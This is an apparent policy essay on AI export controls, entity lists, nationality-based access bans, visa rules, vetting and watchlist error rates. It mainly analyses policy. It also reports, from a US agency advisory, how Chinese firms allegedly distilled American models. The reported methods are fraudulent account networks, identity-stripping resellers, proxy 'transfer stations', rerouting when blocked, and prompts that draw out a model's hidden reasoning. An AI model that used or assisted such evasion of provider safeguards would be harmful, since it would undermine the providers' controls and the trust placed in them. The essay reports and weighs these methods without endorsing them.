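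Some explanations are more specific. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* gives the development of advanced AI and supercomputers as a reason for 12 of that month's additions. One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. In January 2025 Commerce had listed Zhipu AI, the developer now known abroad as Z.AI, for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial recognition software, had been on the list since October 2019 for their alleged part in surveilling and repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

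The case against SenseTime concerns abuse of people in China, while the case against Zhipu concerns who benefits from its research. A foreign observer could accept the first and reject the second, but both companies are on the list as threats to American interests.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, giving risk as its only reason. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department's finding of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Commerce did not state that any chip had been diverted. It will presume that licence applications should be denied. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according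 to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Commerce probably knows more than it published. Its investigators had been examining Megaspeed since 2024. In 2025 they asked Nvidia for sales records, inspected a site with the Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is a good reason to withhold evidence. No charges had been reported by late November.

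The secrecy still puts the accused companies in an odd position. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue every legal avenue. But its denial doesn't answer the charge, because Commerce alleged a risk, and a company can't disprove a risk by showing that nothing has happened yet.

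### Approved for the list, then left off

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in June 2026. Reuters reported that month that the interagency committee had approved adding it in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration was holding off on adding them to avoid angering Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the report and quotes a Chinese academic who welcomed it as "a positive signal".

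The law allows such a delay because the Entity List serves foreign policy as well as security, and a calmer relationship with China might make Americans safer than one more listing would. But if the report is right, outsiders cannot treat the list as a ranking of threats. More than a hundred companies that the responsible committee considered dangerous enough to list could keep buying, while others with no stronger case against them stayed on the list.

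Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of using trade as a weapon. The report about DeepSeek gives some support to the second accusation, because officials who hold back a listing for diplomatic reasons almost inevitably make it a bargaining chip.

Another American measure is on hold. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended this rule for one year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

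### China's own lists

On the day that extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced a matching one. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a further two-month pause in measures against 11 American organisations. China had put them on its "unreliable entity list" in April 2025 and barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. The ministry said the pause was part of implementing what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with the listed organisations, much as American exporters can apply for a licence.

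China also has an export control list. In early June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later Beijing retaliated by adding ten U.S. entities to China's list, including drone makers, defence contractors and two rare-earth mining companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to these entities. The ban also applies to people in other countries who pass on Chinese goods to them.

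The ministry's formal announcement cited national security and non-proliferation. In a separate statement, a spokesperson said the measure followed the "wrongful act" of adding Chinese companies to the Pentagon's list. Beijing was therefore open about retaliating, though its legal justification was security. That justification may be partly true, since some of the ten do make military equipment, but it doesn't explain why Beijing acted within two weeks of the Pentagon.

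For AI models, China relies more on rules about content than on lists of companies. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid output that endangers national security or undermines the state, and they require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Chinese officials thus worry about what an American chatbot might tell Chinese citizens, while American officials worry about what Chinese users might do with it. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, so an engineer in Shanghai who wants to use it faces restrictions from both sides.

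### Six companies accused of distillation

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA moved from general suspicion of Chinese companies to detailed accusations. Their joint advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. An advisory imposes no penalty, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that naming a company this way can be a step toward one.

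The agencies gave more detail than Entity List notices usually contain. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. They accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies said operators spread requests over many accounts and used resellers that remove information about the user, and that a grey market of proxy services, called "transfer stations", hid where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, they said, the software switched to another.

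Some prompts were designed to make a model write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This reasoning is valuable training material because a student model can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone, and providers often hide the steps.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but not that Beijing ordered them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

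The accusations are detailed, but outsiders cannot inspect the underlying traffic to verify them. American developers had made some of them months earlier. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. The agencies may have confirmed such claims with their own intelligence, which would make the evidence much stronger, but readers can't tell what the agencies found themselves from what companies told them.

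One recommendation in the advisory could affect people who have nothing to do with China. The agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A customer wrongly suspected by a company would then get worse answers and have no reason to complain, because nothing would appear wrong.

### When is distillation theft?

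Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that academics and others use distillation on the big companies' models in their research, and that this is largely accepted so long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor (Toner, 2026). The White House similarly treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but calls it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fake accounts, evasion or breaches of an American company's terms, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

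OpenAI and Anthropic write those terms, and both restrict the use of their output to train competing models. Companies with a commercial interest have therefore partly defined the offence the government accuses their competitors of. The fraud is a better ground for the accusation, because opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive whatever the terms say about training.

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

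Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Some of this was done openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. They also warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original work.

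Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike and a critic of Beijing's tech policy, called theft through distillation "part of the reason", according to Just Security.

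The public evidence supports no claim stronger than "part of the reason." It shows that Chinese developers used a great deal of output from American models, but not how good their own models would have been without it. Only the Chinese companies could find that out, by training the same model once with that output and once without.

The timing of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, also counts against the strongest version of the American claim. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Moonshot says K3 is on a par with Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to learn from it. Moonshot could have learned much more from older American models, but those were weaker than Fable 5.

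### How the allies took the June order

Allies lost access to Fable on 12 June despite ranking well on earlier American lists. The Diffusion Rule had placed Britain in the top tier and India in the middle one, yet both lost access on the same terms as Russia. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The order united French politicians who agree on little else. *The Anthropic episode*, an essay by Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, collects their reactions. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off Europe's digital services at will. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, wanted more support for Mistral, the leading French AI company. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Thomas Regnier, a spokesman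 for the European Commission, said that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

Christakis had himself criticised the order for shutting out a French specialist defending a hospital's network while leaving an American cybercriminal untouched. But he rejects the claim that Washington aimed it at Europe. Officials had first wanted Fable withdrawn for everyone, and the only law they could use so quickly applies to foreigners. He therefore attributes the order's wording to the statute and sees it as very little evidence of the government's attitude to France.

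Christakis is probably right about the motive for the shutdown, but the allies have better grounds to complain about how access was restored. His argument relies on Americans having lost access too, but on 26 June Lutnick restored Mythos to his list of American organisations. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting in July. Officials may have meant only to start with the organisations they knew best, but American banks on the list could still start looking for flaws in their own systems before European banks could.

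Christakis accepts that the dependence which worried the French politicians is real, whatever the motive was. He finds the claim that Europe would be "better off without these models" understandable as a long-term hope, but counterproductive as advice to people defending networks today, because it would leave them with weaker tools. Supporting Mistral would not quickly solve this. The strongest models that anyone can download and run on their own machines are Chinese, so a European company that gave up American models for the sake of independence might well end up with one from Moonshot or Alibaba.

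### Too little control or too much

William Reinsch used to run export controls as an under secretary of commerce. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he describes two mistakes officials can make. If they control too little, adversaries get technology with military uses. If they control too much, American companies lose the sales that pay for their next products, while customers turn to foreign alternatives and foreign governments have a reason to develop them. Reinsch says this happened before with products including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

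He faults hawks for assuming that American technology will always be better than everyone else's, and doves for wanting to sell it everywhere while ignoring how much will leak to China and Russia. Hu Qimu, the academic whom Global Times quoted on DeepSeek, also makes the argument about foreign alternatives, claiming that American lists push Chinese companies to innovate. The argument is more persuasive from a former administrator of the controls than from a state newspaper, which has obvious reasons to print it.

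In 2026 customers could use Chinese models instead of American ones. Axios reported in July that American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese models because they were cheaper, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on them. None of these companies had been cut off from American models for long, so price explains much of the shift. The shift also shows that Chinese models were good enough for serious work. Foreign customers who worry about suddenly losing access to American models have another reason to switch.

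This limits what a control on access can achieve. Suppose Washington cuts off both a hospital in Lyon and a hacker in Moscow from Fable, and both download Kimi instead. Each loses only the difference between the two models, so the control does little to stop the hacker unless that difference is large, in which case the hospital loses more too. The hacker may not lose anything, because the transfer stations that the three agencies described in September sell access to people whom American companies refuse, while the hospital's lawyers are unlikely to let it use one.

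The same problem arose with Z.AI, which had been on the Entity List since January 2025. Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese companies, yet the agencies accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models until mid-2026. If they are right, neither the listing nor Anthropic's ban prevented this.

Controls on chips are more likely to work, because chips cannot be downloaded. The Reuters review found that distillation does not remove the need for advanced computing power, so a shortage of chips still holds Chinese developers back. But chips can still reach restricted buyers, which is why Commerce acted against Megaspeed.

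Reinsch ends by comparing the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by tripping the rival or by running faster, and he prefers running faster. If distillation works as well as the American government believes, however, faster American progress would also help Chinese competitors. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that each new generation of American models lets the Chinese developers who distil it lock in further gains. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has argued that this advantage may not last, because the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

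This evidence does little to support excluding allies. The agencies describe organised extraction through thousands of accounts, and a provider can look for that pattern without checking customers' nationality. Exempting allied countries in June would have carried some risk, since a Chinese operator could have opened accounts through France. But the agencies' evidence suggests that such operators were already getting access by other routes, while the French hospital had no other way to use the model.

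## When are people restricted because of their nationality?

The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. An engineer from Toronto who had helped build Fable lost access to it, while an American colleague could legally keep working.

Nearly a week later, many of Anthropic's employees still did not know why the government had acted, according to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*. Other companies worried that they would be next. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully to officials that America's lead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026)). Applying the same rule to every lab would make frontier models much harder to develop, because a company can hardly train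 a model while part of its team waits for permission to access it. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that it might even make developing them illegal, but that goes too far, because Commerce can license individual employees.

### What the government settled

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting that some officials had considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, but that objections from the companies kept the idea out of Trump's executive order of 2 June. About a week before the letter to Anthropic shut out all of the company's foreign employees, the government had also offered to help companies check foreign employees individually. A memorandum signed by Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including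 by "assisting with personnel vetting".

Lutnick's second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees but, as Mayer Brown noted, not to Fable 5. A British engineer at Anthropic could not legally work on Fable 5, even though it was the version with more safeguards, until Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether four days later.

On 1 July, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that officials and AI companies were close to agreeing on voluntary standards that would clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. The White House had still not published its framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) surveyed what was unknown about it. Foreign researchers can work on Fable and Mythos again, but no published rule establishes whether they will be allowed to work on the next model.

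Officials have not given up on export controls either. In October, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, said they can rein in AI labs (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### How many researchers are foreign?

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. According to MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security cites both groups' figures.

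A ban on foreign nationals would shut out fewer of the leading labs' technical staff than the number born abroad, perhaps far fewer, because immigrants who have become American citizens or hold green cards are not foreign persons under export law. The companies don't publish how many people a ban would shut out. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) concludes that a ban locks out most of the labs' own engineers, but that doesn't follow from its estimate that up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born.

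A ban could still do a lot of damage even if it affected fewer people. If one of the four people who understand a safety classifier is French, the other three would have to work without her.

### Proclamation 10043

Visa rules apply earlier, limiting who can come to study and perhaps later join a lab. On 29 May 2020 Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars certain Chinese nationals from entering the US on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied, worked or done research at an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, or who have received funding from one. The strategy is Beijing's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates, green card holders and people in fields that would not help the strategy are exempt.

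The rule depends on both nationality and affiliation, so a Brazilian with a degree from the same Chinese university would not be covered. According to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's site, the State Department has not published the list of organisations or the list of exempt fields, so applicants can't easily tell whether the rule covers them. The organisations probably include the "seven sons of national defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. But more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for classified military research, so a broad reading could cover most of the country's best universities.

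The department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation by autumn 2020, and it refused another 1,964 in the 2021 fiscal year. The Georgetown centre estimated that the rule could block 9% to 15% of Chinese graduate students seeking visas.

The State Department called the rule "focused, moderate, and nuanced" and said it was aimed at a few "bad apples" who come under false pretences. Law and Border replies that the text doesn't require false pretences for a refusal. Someone who at 18 took a mathematics degree at Beihang, one of the seven, and now wants to study machine learning in Illinois can be refused even if nobody suspects them of lying. The government's better argument is that such a person may be honest and still be "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted".

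In September 2025, Republicans on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained that universities were still training people with military ties. Their report, *From Ph.D. to PLA* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), followed an investigation of six universities and counted more than 400 Chinese nationals doing sensitive research at one of them. According to AMAC's *Top American universities training Chinese military specialists*, the committee blamed Biden for not enforcing the proclamation. That is hard to reconcile with the 1,964 refusals, since Biden was president for most of that fiscal year.

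The Indiana broadcaster WFYI (2025) pointed out that the report described no confirmed case of academic espionage at any of the six. The committee's concern could still be valid, because a student can legally learn something in Indiana and then use it in a weapons laboratory in Harbin. But the report's evidence consists of affiliations, and we can learn little from it about how often affiliation leads to harm.

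### Tighter visas since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields" (Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025)). About 277,000 Chinese students were then at American colleges. State Department spokeswoman Tammy Bruce declined to say which fields were critical, saying an answer "might give up our hand". It is easy to defend keeping investigative methods secret, but without knowing the fields, a student choosing between chemistry and computer science can't tell which one might lead the government to revoke her visa.

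In *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*, a post on a conservative blog, LaChance (2026) quotes a count of 40,034 student visas issued to Chinese nationals, 34% below the 2024 figure. Visas for Indians also fell steeply, according to the headline. India is not on any American list of adversaries, so fear of Chinese espionage can't fully explain the declines.

Other measures cover far more people. Under the travel bans, the State Department fully suspended visas for nationals of 12 countries in June 2025 and has since added more countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that the president may suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whose entry he finds detrimental to the United States. In July 2026 the administration set a four-year limit on student visas, citing fraud and, again, national security.

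Courts have blocked some of these restrictions. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, which Rubio had justified by the cost of welfare rather than by security. The judge held that Rubio had ordered officials to refuse eligible applicants "without any basis in law" (PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026)). On 14 September another judge paused the four-year limit, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

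### The China Initiative

It is hard to tell whether officials were right to refuse a visa, because nobody learns what the rejected student would have done. Prosecutions provide much more evidence of whether officials' suspicions were correct. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute economic espionage and technology theft for China's benefit.

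The department never published a full list of its cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021. It found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, and nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers trade secret theft that involves no foreign government. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

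The low conviction rate overstates the weakness of the prosecutions, because some defendants were hackers in China whom no American court could reach and other cases were still pending. Prosecutors also won serious cases. In November 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

The weakest cases were against academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants on official forms. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. They did win a conviction against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese heritage, for lying about his Chinese ties and for tax offences. But making a false statement on a form is very different from passing secrets, and most university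 research is meant for publication.

The Justice Department defended the programme with its own figures. About 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures support the view that Chinese theft is a large problem, but they are weaker as a defence of the programme, because the number of cases prosecutors bring depends partly on where they look.

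Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative after a review. He said he had seen no sign that bias had driven any decision, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. Olsen may well be right about individual prosecutors, but a programme can produce bad cases without any prejudice if it gives prosecutors a reason to treat an incomplete form as a sign of espionage when a Chinese person filled it in.

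The initiative probably also drove scientists away. A Stanford research brief found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after it began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, in which 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. The pandemic and better-paid posts in China also explain some of the departures. Even so, a programme meant to stop knowledge from reaching China seems to have led some scientists to take their knowledge there.

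### Why Beijing keeps its researchers at home

Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that their own experts will leave or reveal secrets. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Around the same time, other news outlets reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

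In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators examined the company's sale to Meta. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the move did not protect its founders from Chinese travel restrictions.

These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the state ordered DeepSeek's parent to collect the passports. If the reports are accurate, the restrictions are harsher than a visa refusal, because a person refused entry to one country can try another. They would also weaken the case for broad American bans, because sending Chinese AI researchers home would help Beijing in its effort to keep them.

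### Checking the person instead

Defence contractors and chip makers have employed foreigners around sensitive technology for decades, using technology control plans, which are written rules about who may see what. Just Security proposes that AI labs do the same and check employees more closely the more damage they could do. For most staff, a lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. Employees who test whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon would face questions about foreign contacts. The few who can copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would need something like a security clearance, with continuing checks afterwards. The lab would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

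Under American arms export rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from certain transfers, and a company may screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties.

Employers can apply a nationality rule to staff quickly, by checking passports. But the rule shuts out many harmless people for each dangerous one, and it doesn't stop citizens who would sell secrets for money. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies and the Chinese state. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped him, but it would also have excluded all his innocent compatriots at Google. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account and had a colleague scan his badge at the office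 while he was in China. Good monitoring could have caught either of these, whatever the employee's nationality.

Individual checks take more work. When an employee needs a licence, the company has to apply for that one person, submit a résumé, and keep them away from the controlled work until the Commerce Department answers. This will be harder for a small lab than for Google. Visa screening shows how slow such checks can be. In Law and Border, a lawyer describes a client who waited eight years for clearance. The lawyer opposes Proclamation 10043, but has also seen these checks catch scientists who were hiding ties to the Chinese military.

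State law also makes it harder to vet employees. In California, where most frontier labs are based, an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally tell that person and offer them a copy of the report. A company looking for signs of foreign intelligence work may not want to share its findings. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but an engineer who failed the check would not know what concerns she had to answer.

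None of this would have helped Anthropic's ordinary customers in June, because a company can interview a few thousand employees but not everyone who uses a chatbot. For the public, the realistic alternative to a nationality rule is to monitor account activity.

Vetting is fairer in principle than a ban based on birthplace because it gives a person something to dispute. An engineer can explain, for example, that he went to Chengdu to see his mother. The difference shrinks if the vetter counts every contact with people in China against him. Almost anyone who grew up there still has such contacts, so a careless check would exclude nearly the same people as a ban.

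Even the Just Security article accepts that labs may need to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, while still letting them use models in general. Commerce has licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, and the arms export rules have a policy of refusing them.

### Relatives abroad

The most serious argument for considering nationality is that a researcher's home government could coerce her, whatever her loyalties. Even an honest researcher may hand over a file if the police visit her parents in Nanjing. Supporters of Rubio's visa policy make a related claim, that Chinese agents "monitor, surveil, and coerce" students in the United States (The Blaze's *Rubio to aggressively revoke Chinese nationals' student visas*). If so, a clean record is poor evidence of safety, because the pressure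 may begin only after a lab has given someone access to something valuable.

This is a good reason to ask where a person's family lives, but a passport is poor evidence of that. The June order shut out a Chinese citizen whose whole family had moved to Vancouver, but not an American citizen whose parents live in Nanjing. American security clearance officials handle the problem more directly. They ask citizens about relatives abroad and weigh whether a foreign government could use those relatives to apply pressure.

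Asking employees about their family once is not enough, because parents age, move or come to the attention of an official. A lab therefore needs employees to report threats against their family. An engineer who expects to lose his job, and perhaps his visa, for reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet, as the person making the threat wants him to.

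## How often do threat labels turn out to be wrong?

Any method of finding bad actors makes mistakes, whether it relies on nationality, family ties or behaviour. If bad actors are rare, most of the people flagged by even a good method will be innocent. The following example, which uses invented figures, shows why.

A hypothetical AI company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 intend serious misuse. Its screening for suspicious behaviour catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 900 people correctly and 99,990 wrongly. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the screening wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, it would still flag about 11 innocent people for every malicious one.

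Now suppose a government tells the company to block all foreigners instead. They make up 8 million of the users, and 600 of them are malicious.

| Invented example | Screen for behaviour | Ban on foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users blocked | 900 | 600 |
| Malicious users missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless users blocked | 99,990 | 7,999,400 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.89% | 0.0075% |
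| Harmless users blocked per malicious one | about 111 | about 13,300 |

### When a crude rule is worth its cost

A rule can be worthwhile even if nearly everyone it blocks is harmless, as long as it prevents enough harm. Let H be the average harm prevented by blocking one malicious user, and C the average loss from blocking one harmless user. The screen does more good than harm if 900 × H is greater than 99,990 × C, so H must be more than about 111 times C. For the ban, 600 × H must be greater than 7,999,400 × C, so H must be more than about 13,300 times C.

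If losing the model costs a harmless user $100 on average, the screen is worthwhile when the average malicious user would do more than about $11,100 of damage, and the ban when that figure is above $1.33 million. Fraudsters who would each steal $50,000 justify the screen but not the ban. But a small chance of catastrophe can justify even a crude rule like the ban. If each of the 600 malicious foreigners had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 million per malicious user, which is well above the ban's threshold.

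The argument is much weaker if the company already has a screen that works equally well on foreigners, because the screen catches 540 of the 600 without a ban. Adding the ban would stop only the other 60, while blocking another 7.9 million harmless people. H would have to be about 132,000 times C, or $13.2 million, and the risk of a $10 billion disaster would no longer justify the ban. A crude rule is therefore easiest to defend as a stopgap until officials have a better method they trust. Commerce could argue that it was in this position in June, because researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

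H includes only the harm that the rule prevents. If nine in ten malicious users can do the same damage with a Chinese model, H falls to a tenth of its value. C can also be far higher than $100, for example if the blocked user is looking for flaws in a hospital's network.

Officials who restrict access to AI have to guess at most of these numbers. Anthropic has published a catch rate for Fable's new classifier, but no one can work out from that rate alone how many harmless users the classifier blocks for each malicious one. Governments have kept lists of suspected terrorists and suspect companies for much longer, and courts and auditors have examined some of those lists closely.

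### Three no-fly cases

On 2 January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford University, was prevented from flying out of San Francisco. The State Department later refused her a visa to return to the United States. After a five-day trial, Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) traced her troubles to an FBI agent's mistake on a form. The agent had ticked the boxes "in exactly the opposite way from the instructions", accidentally nominating her for the no-fly list, according to passages from the ruling in Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014).

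The agent learned of his mistake eight years later, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath. The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box* reports that the government hid the error during her nine-year effort to clear her name. At the trial, government lawyers conceded that she was not a threat to national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'No Fly List' ruling unsealed*. Her daughter, who tried to fly in for the hearing, was also wrongly on a no-fly list.

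A routine check of the list against the paperwork would not have helped Ibrahim, because the two matched. Finding the mistake required asking the agent what he had meant to write, and nobody did that until she sued.

In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 American citizens and permanent residents sued because they could not board flights and the government would not tell them whether they were on the No Fly List, or why. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had to give them a real chance to correct mistakes. That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. It did not say whether it had ever listed them by mistake, so it is unclear how many of the seven, if any, had been wrongly listed.

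Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who emigrated from Sudan, travelled there on business in 2009. According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), two FBI agents told him at the American embassy that he could not fly home because he was on the No Fly List. He says they offered to remove him if he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him, promised not to put him back on the basis of "currently available information", and argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. The justices unanimously disagreed. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules no-fly list dispute can go forward*, explains their worry that a defendant could otherwise stop the disputed conduct, wait for the court to dismiss the case, and start again.

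The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch called the judgment "provisional" because no court had yet tested Fikre's allegations. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the FBI was wrong to list him, but it does make it harder for the government to avoid the question by quietly removing a person who sues from the list. In August 2025 an appeals court relied on the ruling to revive a similar claim by a former airman, according to Law360's page on *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

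### What auditors found when they took a sample

Lawsuits can show how an error happens, but not how often. When a prosecution goes to trial, as some from the China Initiative did, a judge or jury has to decide whether the government has proved its accusation. But a person can stay on a list for years without anyone deciding whether the suspicion was right. Estimating a list's error rate therefore requires checking a sample of its entries.

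In 2007 the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, tested 105 records from the terrorist watchlist, which includes the no-fly list. The records had already been through a routine quality check, but 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies. That doesn't mean 38% of the people were innocent, because a record can contain a wrong detail about a real suspect. But wrong details also cause trouble for people who aren't on the list. By May 2007 border guards, police and other officials had called the watchlist's operators more than 99,000 times about a possible match. In 43% of those calls, the person they were checking was not the person on the list.

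The watchlist's managers had also discovered 2,682 records that were not reaching any of the screening databases, and concluded that 2,118 of them should not have been on the watchlist. These entries probably harmed nobody, since screening officials could not see them, but they show how long useless records can stay on the list if nobody looks for them.

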